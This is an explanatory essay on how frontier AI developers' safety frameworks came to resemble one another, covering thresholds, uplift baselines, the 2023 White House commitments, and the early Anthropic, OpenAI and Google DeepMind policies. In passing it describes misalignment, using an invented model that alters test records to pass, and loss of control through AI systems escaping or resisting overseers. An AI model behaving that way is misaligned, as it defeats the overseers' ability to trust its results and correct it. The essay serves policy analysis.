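# How frontier AI developers' safety frameworks grew alike, and where they still differ

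## What a safety framework is and what it means for frameworks to converge

A safety framework is a document in which a frontier AI developer sets out how it will test its models for severe risks and respond to the results. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the day. Severe risks are those of harm on the scale of a disaster. California's law on the subject sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. Titles vary by company, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR.

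The twelve documents are quite similar. Whether that is reassuring depends on which parts are similar and how they came to be that way.

### The steps, with an invented model

The logic of a framework is conditional. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe its core as a set of if-then commitments: if a model shows a stated ability, then the developer applies stated protections. Suppose that a developer called Harrow has just trained a model, Harrow-4. (The company, the model and every figure about them are invented.)

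Harrow begins with a threat model, which describes how an AI system could lead to severe harm, including who acts, with what help and for what purpose. In one of its threat models, a person with an undergraduate science degree and no expert colleagues uses the AI system for several months to make a known biological weapon. This threat falls under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). The description of the person matters because advice that greatly improves a novice's chances may be of no use to a state laboratory.

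Harrow then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. It chooses a doubling of the novice's chance of drawing up a plan that specialists judge workable. To see whether Harrow-4 has reached that level, Harrow measures uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, relative to a stated baseline. Of the volunteers who have only a search engine, 10 per cent succeed, compared with 30 per cent of those who also have Harrow-4. The model has tripled the success rate, so it is over the threshold.

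But suppose Harrow had given the comparison group last year's chatbots as well, and 24 per cent of that group had succeeded. The ratio would then be 1.25, and the same model would be under the threshold. Real developers also choose different baselines. In the versions that METR compared, OpenAI measures help with biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures against a world without generative AI. If a developer keeps updating its baseline to include the latest models on the market, each new model is compared only with a slightly less dangerous predecessor, so a long series of releases could add up to a large increase in risk without any one of them crossing the threshold.

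The test can also underestimate what a model can do. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will appear unable to answer them even when it can, so Harrow's testers use a version with the refusals removed and give it the tools that a determined attacker would have. Developers call this elicitation. OpenAI treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

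Harrow-4 is over the threshold, so Harrow adds safeguards. A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk, such as refusing dangerous requests, limiting access or protecting a model's weights from theft. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run it without any filters. Harrow restores the refusals, filters questions and answers, and tightens its security. It then pays outside specialists to try to get past these safeguards. They succeed in three attempts out of a hundred, which is above the framework's limit of one.

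At this point a halting condition applies, which is a statement of when a developer will stop developing or deploying a model. Harrow has promised not to release a model that fails the one-in-a-hundred test, so it does not release Harrow-4. A developer gives up much less by halting deployment than by halting development, and developers often treat the two separately. In the version of its framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, Meta promises not to release a model at its "high" level and to stop developing one at its "critical" level. It makes the second promise because thieves can steal a model that was never released.

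A rival might release an equally capable model with weak protections while Harrow is still making repairs. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer change its safeguards in response to what rivals do. Under such a clause, Harrow might release its model at three in a hundred, on the ground that holding back no longer keeps much from the would-be attacker. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, note that each developer's measures protect less if others do not adopt comparable ones, and they quote Google DeepMind and Anthropic acknowledging this.

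### Risks without an attacker

Other threat models involve no malicious person. One is AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. The fear is that their abilities would then grow faster than anyone could test them. Another is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or acts in ways that its developer did not intend. A minor case would be Harrow-4 altering the records of a test in order to pass it.

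Misalignment can lead to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Writers use the phrase for different events. Many mean a system that escapes or resists its overseers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes a passive form, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

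A common-mode failure occurs when several supposedly separate protections fail together because they share a cause. If Harrow trained two filters on the same collection of past attacks, both would miss an attack that the collection lacks. The same can happen between companies. If every developer tests for the same threat models and harm occurs in a way that none of them listed, no framework calls for a response. An error could also spread through a rule used by G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi. G42 presumes that its own model is below a threshold if it scores lower on open benchmarks than an outside developer's model that evaluators have placed definitively below that threshold. The rule sensibly avoids duplicate work, but G42 inherits any mistake in the evaluation of the outside model.

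### Likeness in structure, content and conduct

Two frameworks are alike in structure when they have the same parts: threat models, thresholds, tests, safeguards, and halting conditions. Most comparisons begin with structure because a reader can check it by reading the documents side by side.

Likeness in content asks for more: the same threat models, and thresholds at the same level. Here matching headings can mislead. Take cyberattacks, in the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared. OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns what a model can do, for instance automate a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's concerns what follows in the world, namely additional expected harm at severe scale. For a given type of attack, Anterola and colleagues write expected harm as

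E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. A model might raise P far enough to meet OpenAI's description while N or h stays small, in which case the product need not reach Google DeepMind's line. The same model would be above one company's threshold and below the other's. Anthropic, in its version of February 2026, has no threshold for cyberattacks at all.

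Two frameworks can list the same risk and still commit their developers to different things. xAI and Naver both list loss of control. One of xAI's conditions for deployment is a limit on a score: a model must be dishonest less than half the time on a particular benchmark. Naver instead plans a schedule of evaluations, with one every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

Two developers are alike in conduct if, given the same test result, they would make the same decision to delay, restrict or release a model. Reading their frameworks cannot establish this. Harrow and a rival could publish the same one-in-a-hundred rule, but Harrow could give its hired attackers six weeks while the rival allowed them an afternoon. Bengio and colleagues report that outside assessments of compliance remain limited, with no standardised external audits, and cite a study that found earlier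 voluntary commitments were fulfilled unevenly.

Companies can also make similar decisions without sharing a threshold. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several companies with different thresholds released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. I think this episode is stronger evidence of convergence than matching definitions, although it concerns only one kind of risk.

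### Four ways to become alike

Frameworks might grow alike because developers copy one another, make voluntary agreements, follow the same laws, or reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. The cause affects how much trust a shared view deserves. Agreement among twelve developers is evidence that they are right if each examined the question separately, but if eleven copied the twelfth, it reflects only one developer's judgement.

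The best evidence of imitation is a shared detail that nothing else would explain, such as an unusual number or an odd omission repeated without a reason. Scholars of old manuscripts similarly use a repeated copying error to show that one text descends from another. Some safety frameworks share terms. Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds", while OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all have tiers named "high" and "critical". These are stock words for grading risks, so they are weak evidence of imitation.

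Frameworks may have converged because companies voluntarily agreed to common terms, and the text and date of an agreement help to test that explanation. Companies promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023 (Tech Newsday, *Google, Microsoft form group to create best practices for emerging AI models*, 2023), and its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists standardised evaluation protocols among its aims. If agreement is the cause, a change should follow the signing, match the agreed text, and be rarer among comparable companies that did not sign. Timing alone is not enough to identify the cause. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025, which could be because signatories kept the Seoul promise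 or because latecomers copied documents already in circulation.

Companies that haven't signed an agreement can help show whether it caused frameworks to converge. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) dates the Paris call for AI safety and security to 9 November 2026. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google or Meta, agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. Google is a poor comparison because it is also working with OpenAI and Anthropic on a separate standards body, as OpenAI confirmed in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Meta is a better comparison because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according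 to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). If Meta adopts the same standards, it must have a reason other than having signed the call itself.

If law caused frameworks to converge, their wording should follow the statute, the changes should come near the date the duty begins, and companies the law doesn't cover should lag. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets them choose the thresholds. A law of this kind can make frameworks alike in structure while their content stays as varied as before. It also cannot explain similarities that predate it. METR found capability thresholds in every framework it studied in August 2024, before California passed SB 53 and before the European Union published its Code of Practice in 2025.

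Companies also influence lawmakers. Three US states have enacted statutes on safety frameworks, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to the policy group ARI (2026). OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* favours harmonised state laws. When a statute matches a company's framework, then, either may have shaped the other. Australia could eventually provide a clearer test of the direction of influence. Its government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would require frontier developers to publish frameworks, but there is no draft legislation yet, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

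It is hardest to show that developers reached the same conclusion separately. Good evidence would be different teams getting matching results with different methods, and revising their thresholds when the results changed, whether or not a rival had moved first. When Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common numerical floors, they could produce an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks, with large uncertainty, but found the evidence on biological risk too thin for any defensible figure. If two developers now announced the same precise biological threshold, shared evidence would therefore be an unlikely explanation. A shared worry about biological risk needs much less evidence, since the general argument for it is available to everyone.

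Public statements by rivals are ambiguous in the same way. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* describes how the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for regulating frontier AI within five weeks of one another in 2026, with closely matching diagnoses. They may have drawn the same conclusion from the same events, or those who published later may have read the earlier plans.

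A similarity can spread in several of these ways in turn, beginning as one company's practice, then entering a joint pledge and later a statute. The order of events at least rules out some explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments |
| 26 July 2023 | Announcement of the Frontier Model Forum |
| September 2023 | First safety framework |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
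| 2025 | EU Code of Practice; California's SB 53 |
| February 2026 | Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework |
| July 2026 | Proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body |
| 15 September 2026 | OpenAI's confirmation of joint work on a standards body |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris call for AI safety and security |
| 10 November 2026 | Australian plan for mandatory safety frameworks |

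## The White House voluntary commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the US government on 21 July 2023, according to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* The commitments are set out in a three-page White House document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first safety framework appeared two months later, and the commitments are the earliest joint agreement that could have made the frameworks alike.

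Where the commitments concern particular models, they cover only generative models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time. The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so these commitments applied to no model then on the market. A company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could have kept releasing models that the promises about testing and reporting never covered.

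### Safety, security and trust

Under the heading of safety, the companies promised to red-team their models for every major release in scope. Red-teaming means attacking a model, or coaxing it into dangerous behaviour, in order to find its weaknesses, and the companies agreed to bring in independent experts for it. They would give significant attention to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model lowering the barriers to developing or using a weapon;
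- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities;
- the effects of tool use, including the capacity to control physical systems;
- the capacity of a model to copy itself;
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

The phrase about lowering barriers contains the idea of uplift but gives no baseline or amount. The list also omits nuclear weapons, the N in CBRN.

The companies' other safety commitment was to work toward sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards. To do this, they would set up or join a forum to develop and adopt shared standards. Four of the seven announced the Frontier Model Forum five days later.

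Under security, the companies promised to protect unreleased model weights by storing them securely, limiting access to staff who need it, and running a programme to detect insider threats. They also promised bounties or prizes for outsiders who report flaws. The four commitments under trust were to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish a report with each significant new model in scope, do research on societal risks, and build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

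Some of these promises require specific things, such as an insider threat programme, a bounty, a watermark or a published report. An inspector with access to the company could check them all, and a member of the public could check most. Other promises don't define how much is enough. For example, the companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy and empowering trust and safety teams. Even the concrete promises did not specify how much effort they required. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, pointed out that a bounty that excludes many of a model's faults arguably still complies.

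Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, White House, 2023). Most of them were not competing to build the world's most powerful model, so the original scope would have required little of them. The second-round text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (White House, 2023), therefore covers models more powerful than the signing company's own best existing model. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

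### What the text did not ask for

The companies promised to test their models, but not to act on the results in any particular way. Harrow, the invented developer, would have had to red-team Harrow-4 with outside help and publish a report, but it could then have released the model whether its safeguards failed 3% or 30% of the time. The commitments contain no capability thresholds or halting conditions, and the companies did not promise to publish frameworks setting their own.

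Within months, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, compared the commitments with the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, which sorts an organisation's work into four functions: governing, mapping risks, measuring them and managing them. They found that the commitments covered mapping and measuring fairly well, but that managing was "noticeably absent". Nothing explicitly tied test results to decisions about deployment. Their suggestions for future commitments included reviews before release and monitoring after it, and they raised the possibility of thresholds for how much risk a company would tolerate. They acknowledged that nobody had meant the commitments to be comprehensive.

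GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* found the same gap on the release of model weights, which divided the signatories. Meta had let anyone download some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant, sometimes because they feared misuse. The announcement left each company to decide when to release weights. All seven could sign because the text did not resolve this disagreement, and a halting condition would have forced them to address it.

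### What came back in the frameworks

Several of the 2023 risk areas, including biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, also appear in the frameworks described earlier. Self-replication fits under what xAI and Naver list as loss of control, because a model that can copy itself is harder to shut down. Tool use also appears in the frameworks, but as part of elicitation rather than as a risk area. Bias and discrimination fall outside the purpose of a safety framework.

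Testing by outside experts and the protection of model weights also carried over from the 2023 text and are now ordinary parts of a framework. The 2023 list does not include AI R&D automation or misalignment, except perhaps for the line about self-copying. Companies that signed the same list also did not end up with the same thresholds. Anthropic, for example, promised to test for cyber capabilities, but its February 2026 framework has no threshold for them.

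### Whether the companies kept their promises

A year after the signing, Transformer reported that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. The bounty programmes of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although this is explicitly mentioned in the commitments. Meta replied that it assessed autonomous cyber capabilities, which one could regard as a precursor to self-copying. *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven companies directly about the commitments, and six replied. It found that red-teaming and watermarking had increased, but according to the Benton Institute summary, it was unclear what the commitments had changed.

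The most thorough study is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on each one, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers separately made all 480 judgements and agreed on 75.6 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the commitments.

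OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. Apple came last with 13.3, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The mean was 53.3 per cent. By commitment, the averages were:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
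| Outside reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The average score for weight security is either 17 or 23 per cent, because the paper gives two different scores for Palantir. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, which produces the lower average, while the table of scores shows it with full marks, which produces the higher one. Either way, weight security has the lowest average score of the eight commitments.

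The watermarking score is high partly because half of the companies make no models that produce audio or images, and most of these received the points without having to watermark anything. The eight companies that do make such models still averaged 83.9 per cent.

The red-teaming score matters most for the history of safety frameworks, and it is almost as low as the score for bounties. Seven of the 16 companies had documented internal red-teaming, and eight had documented external red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had covered all the risk areas in the commitments. They were also the only companies to receive credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

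Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for the eight that signed in September. The two results largely overlap because the first seven signatories were the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7 per cent, no better than most of the later group. This might suggest that membership matters more than signing early, but Inflection is only one company. Neither result is evidence that joining the Forum or signing early improved a company's conduct. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. Some commitments hardly fitted the later group, whose companies promised to protect model weights even though most of them do not develop models.

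### What public documents cannot show

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may have done the work without disclosing it. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, was mainly a promise to publish, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. The low score for weight security could therefore reflect poor security, sensible secrecy or both. Secrecy is unlikely to explain all of it, since for each part of the weight security commitment at least one company published something.

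A score of 1 is also limited evidence, because it shows only that a company described a practice. A week of red-teaming can earn the same point as six months. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that worked against them. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Transformer reported that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models, while Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for bounties. Either the programme changed during 2024 or the two applied different standards.

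The totals also depend on how the researchers divided the commitments into indicators. Public reporting has seven indicators and bounties have two, so a company that publishes a lot scores well overall. If each commitment counted equally, the average would fall from 53 to 49 per cent and Microsoft would overtake Google.

A score can't show what a company would have done without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months explaining what they did for each commitment, partly to make clear what they changed. Anthropic already has a page that matches its actions to its promises, which helps readers check them but is the company's own account.

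### After the change of administration

The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The voluntary commitments were the companies' own promises, so there was no order to rescind, and Wang and colleagues note that the commitments "were not undone". But nobody had ever set up a way to monitor them. The Biden administration had said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, and those reminders ended when it left office.

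The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The text does not specify whose regulations would count. California's SB 53 partly overlaps with the promises on testing and reporting, but it is a state law. A company could therefore argue either that its promises still stand or that some of them have lapsed.

### How much of the later likeness the agreement explains

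The commitments most resemble the later frameworks in their list of dangers and in a few practices, but even there the companies may have been writing down what they already did. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* observed that the signatories would already be red-teaming their models before release, and that several already published some information about them. If so, the commitments and the frameworks are alike because both describe existing practices. The companies' record on testing for self-copying is also evidence against the commitments having had a strong effect. Self-copying was among the more unusual items on the list, and a year later two of the seven companies that had promised to test for it apparently did not.

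The frameworks' if-then structure cannot come from the White House commitments, which don't contain it. Companies also didn't have to sign the commitments to have a framework, since G42, Naver and xAI each have one and none of them signed in any of the three rounds. All three signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, which better explain their frameworks.

The promise to join a forum and adopt shared standards there may have done more than the list of risks to make the frameworks alike, since it committed rivals to working out common practices together. But four of the companies founded the Frontier Model Forum only five days after signing, so they had probably begun planning it beforehand. If so, the promise described a step they already meant to take.

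## The first three frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The White House commitments required companies to test their models but attached no consequences to the results. METR, then called ARC Evals, was already working on a way to tie consequences to test results. Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023, and METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described the general idea a week later.

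Anthropic published its framework first, but the idea did not start there. Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. It also mentioned emerging policy proposals from the UK, the EU and the US.

### METR's proposal

A responsible scaling policy, as METR defined it, specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. The developer should state which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe and which protections it relies on. It should also explain how it will detect early warning signs, whether it will pause if protections fall behind, and how outsiders can check that it follows the policy.

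METR hoped a conditional rule would win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry. Development would stop if tests found dangerous abilities and continue if they didn't, so each side should expect the rule to give the result it favoured. As METR acknowledged, this argument works only if the tests are accurate. Someone who expects the tests to miss dangerous abilities has little reason to accept the rule.

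METR also foresaw that cautious developers might slow down while others rushed ahead. It suggested an early form of competitor clause, under which a developer that had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger from rivals could continue scaling, but would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. METR did not expect voluntary policies to be enough, and it revised its post in October 2023 after readers worried that it was proposing such policies as a substitute for regulation.

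### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic loosely based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow when handling dangerous pathogens. In both systems, a higher level requires stricter precautions. ASL-1 covers harmless systems, such as one that only plays chess. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. Many of the measures required at that level repeated Anthropic's White House commitments, and the levels above it added stricter ones.

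A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from this baseline because a rival's dangerous product would not make its own acceptable. This keeps the baseline from rising with every release. A model would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

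Anthropic pointed out that the comparison with biosafety is limited, because the highest biosafety levels include existing pathogens, while the higher AI levels describe systems that nobody has built. It therefore left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken without any improvements in method, so it also counts gains from better algorithms. The tests were meant to give a warning well before the real danger, with a safety buffer of a factor of six. Suppose a model would become dangerous at an effective compute of C. The tests should then trigger at C/6. In the worst case, a model just below C/6 passes, and the next test comes at

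4 × C/6 = 2C/3,

which is still below C. The calculation assumes that danger rises predictably with effective compute and that the testers elicit nearly everything the model can do. Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on a model's capabilities.

If a test indicated that a model was close to the next level before the security measures for that level were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could replace a test that proved overcautious. If the model was in fact close to the next level, training would resume only once the measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its exception for rivals was narrower than METR's. Anthropic could loosen the restrictions if a clearly bad actor,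 such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe.

### The UK government's request

The British government planned an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park for 1 and 2 November 2023. In September, its technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies for their safety policies, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government lists replies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These are the first seven White House signatories, with Google DeepMind answering for Google.

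The request covered nine areas. On 27 October the UK Government published its own guide to them, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Six of the nine came from the July commitments. The government added three: preventing misuse, controls on training data, and "responsible capability scaling", which it put first. Under this heading it described much of what METR had proposed: developers should set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if the safeguards are missing. Thresholds should be specific enough for observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has crossed them.

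The guide listed options and was not binding. It also partly described existing practice, since the UK Government had collected processes that some companies already followed. In the accompanying press release, the government claimed that "several" companies were already putting capability scaling into action. Anthropic had published a framework by then, but OpenAI (2023) had said a day earlier, in an update written for the summit, that its own was still under development.

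### OpenAI's scorecard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed on 18 December 2023. Anthropic gave a whole model one safety level, but OpenAI scored each model from low to critical in each of four risk categories. A model could score high in cybersecurity and low in the other three, in which case OpenAI could design safeguards for cybersecurity alone.

OpenAI also gave each category two scores, one before safeguards and one after. The score before safeguards determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model's weights, because a thief could get round the safeguards. The score after safeguards determined whether OpenAI could release the model or develop it further. A forecast could also halt development. In one hypothetical scenario, researchers discover a better prompting technique and project that a model still in training will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within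 six months, so OpenAI stops developing it until sufficient safeguards are in place. Anthropic also planned to forecast its models' abilities, but only to inform its executives and board.

OpenAI's framework added persuasion as a risk category, and rated a model critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind included a persuasion threshold in the first version of its framework. OpenAI later moved persuasion out of its own, as it explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

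The beta version of OpenAI's framework left much of the testing unspecified. OpenAI labelled its example tests as illustrative and wrote "X%" where the results would go. The framework was more specific about who would decide. A Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could reverse the decision.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

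Google DeepMind (2024) published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Its researchers identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then looked for the minimum abilities it would need to contribute to that harm. From this work, they defined seven Critical Capability Levels in four areas. One level describes a model that could significantly speed up AI research at a leading laboratory, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress.

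AI R&D automation became more prominent over the eight months. Anthropic had mentioned it only in an early guess about ASL-4, and OpenAI had included it under model autonomy, but Google DeepMind made it a separate area with two levels. Google DeepMind's list of risks was otherwise narrower than OpenAI's. The framework covered biological threats but not yet chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, and it left misalignment to a future version.

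Google DeepMind also described five levels of security and four of deployment safeguards, numbered from zero. It did not decide which levels each critical capability would require. The framework was exploratory, and the company aimed to implement it by early 2025.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | ASL-1 to ASL-3 defined, higher levels left open | Low, medium, high and critical in each category | Seven critical capability levels |
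| Risk areas | Misuse, including CBRN and cyber; autonomy and replication | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, machine learning R&D |
| When to test | Every 4x in effective compute and every 3 months | As often as needed, including at more than 2x in effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Every 6x in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress (an aim) |
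| Halting deployment | Until the next level's safeguards are in place | Above "medium" after safeguards | Hold, or use additional protocols, until safeguards are ready |
| Halting development | Until the next level's security measures are in place | Above "high" after safeguards, except for work that improves safety | Hold, or use additional protocols, until security is ready |

As effective compute grows 64-fold, Anthropic's rule requires three rounds of tests, OpenAI's about six and Google DeepMind's two, not counting tests required after a set time. An outside critique, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, gives Google DeepMind's safety buffer as at least a factor of six. A buffer of exactly six would leave no slack with a sixfold testing interval, because a model just below the warning line at one test could be just below the dangerous level at the next.

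The halting conditions also differ in strength. Anthropic committed to a pause, while Google DeepMind would put a model on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. That option may be sensible when the first test was crude, but it also lets the company continue without the safeguards it had planned.

### What METR found in common

In August 2024 METR compared the three documents in the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It identified eight shared elements: threat models, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, halting conditions, efforts to elicit a model's full capabilities, a testing schedule, accountability, and provisions for updating the policy. It also listed four shared threat models: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, autonomous replication, and automated AI research.

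METR had proposed the idea whose spread it was judging, and it had advised one of the three companies. But it printed the relevant passages side by side, so readers can check its findings, and the passages show that some of the similarities are slight. Under cyberattacks and AI research, METR's comparison quotes thresholds from OpenAI and Google DeepMind but nothing from Anthropic. Anthropic had named cyber threats as a kind of misuse without setting a separate threshold for them, and it had discussed automated research only in its guess about ASL-4. Under accountability, METR itself described the shared element as "exploratory intentions".

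The eight elements are therefore good evidence that the frameworks share a structure, but weaker evidence that their content is similar. All three companies had accepted that they should set thresholds in advance, test for them on a schedule and link the results to decisions.

### Imitation or government prompting

OpenAI's framework shares some details with Anthropic's that writing a safety framework did not require. Anthropic distinguished risks "that arise from active use" of a model from those that arise from merely possessing it, and called its measures against the second kind containment. Three months later, OpenAI divided its safeguards into containment measures, for risks related to possession, and deployment measures, for "risks from active use of a frontier model". Both companies also set the financial scale of a catastrophe at hundreds of billions of dollars, without deriving that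 figure from anything. California later set its threshold at a billion dollars, which shows that the companies could have chosen a very different figure.

Other similarities are weaker evidence. Both companies used textbooks and search engines as a baseline for weapons advice, but these are the obvious alternatives to a chatbot. Both also used effective compute as a measure, which was natural for companies that already planned their training runs around computing power.

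OpenAI credited other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies" and linked the phrase to METR's post, without singling out Anthropic. METR's post similarly distinguishes the security needed before building a dangerous model from the restrictions needed before deploying it. But it contains neither Anthropic's wording nor the figure for damage, so OpenAI probably took those from Anthropic's document. The wording and figure could also have reached both companies through unpublished advice from METR, which had been consulting several parties about such policies. Either way, OpenAI did more than copy, since it built its scorecard on a different principle.

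Government prompting explains the timing of the frameworks better than their content. In an update addressed to the UK summit, OpenAI announced that it was preparing a framework. Google DeepMind published its framework the week before the next summit, in Seoul, where it planned to discuss the document, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. The company's announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), also used the British government's term, "Responsible Capability Scaling", for the company's approach.

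The British request is a poor explanation for Anthropic's framework. Donelan made it in the same month that Anthropic published, and a policy with levels, test intervals and technical appendices would have taken longer to write. Earlier conversations with officials could still have contributed. METR's post of 26 September already cited a speech by Donelan on responsible scaling. Anthropic's reply to the government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, welcomed Britain's support for the approach, agreed that such a protocol was key, and continued: "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy". "This" could refer to the government's support or to Anthropic's own view.

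The government's request and Anthropic's example were not enough to get every company to publish a detailed framework. Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft received the same request as the other three and could also read Anthropic's policy. They sent the government descriptions of their safety practices, but by August 2024 METR counted only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as frontier developers with detailed frameworks.

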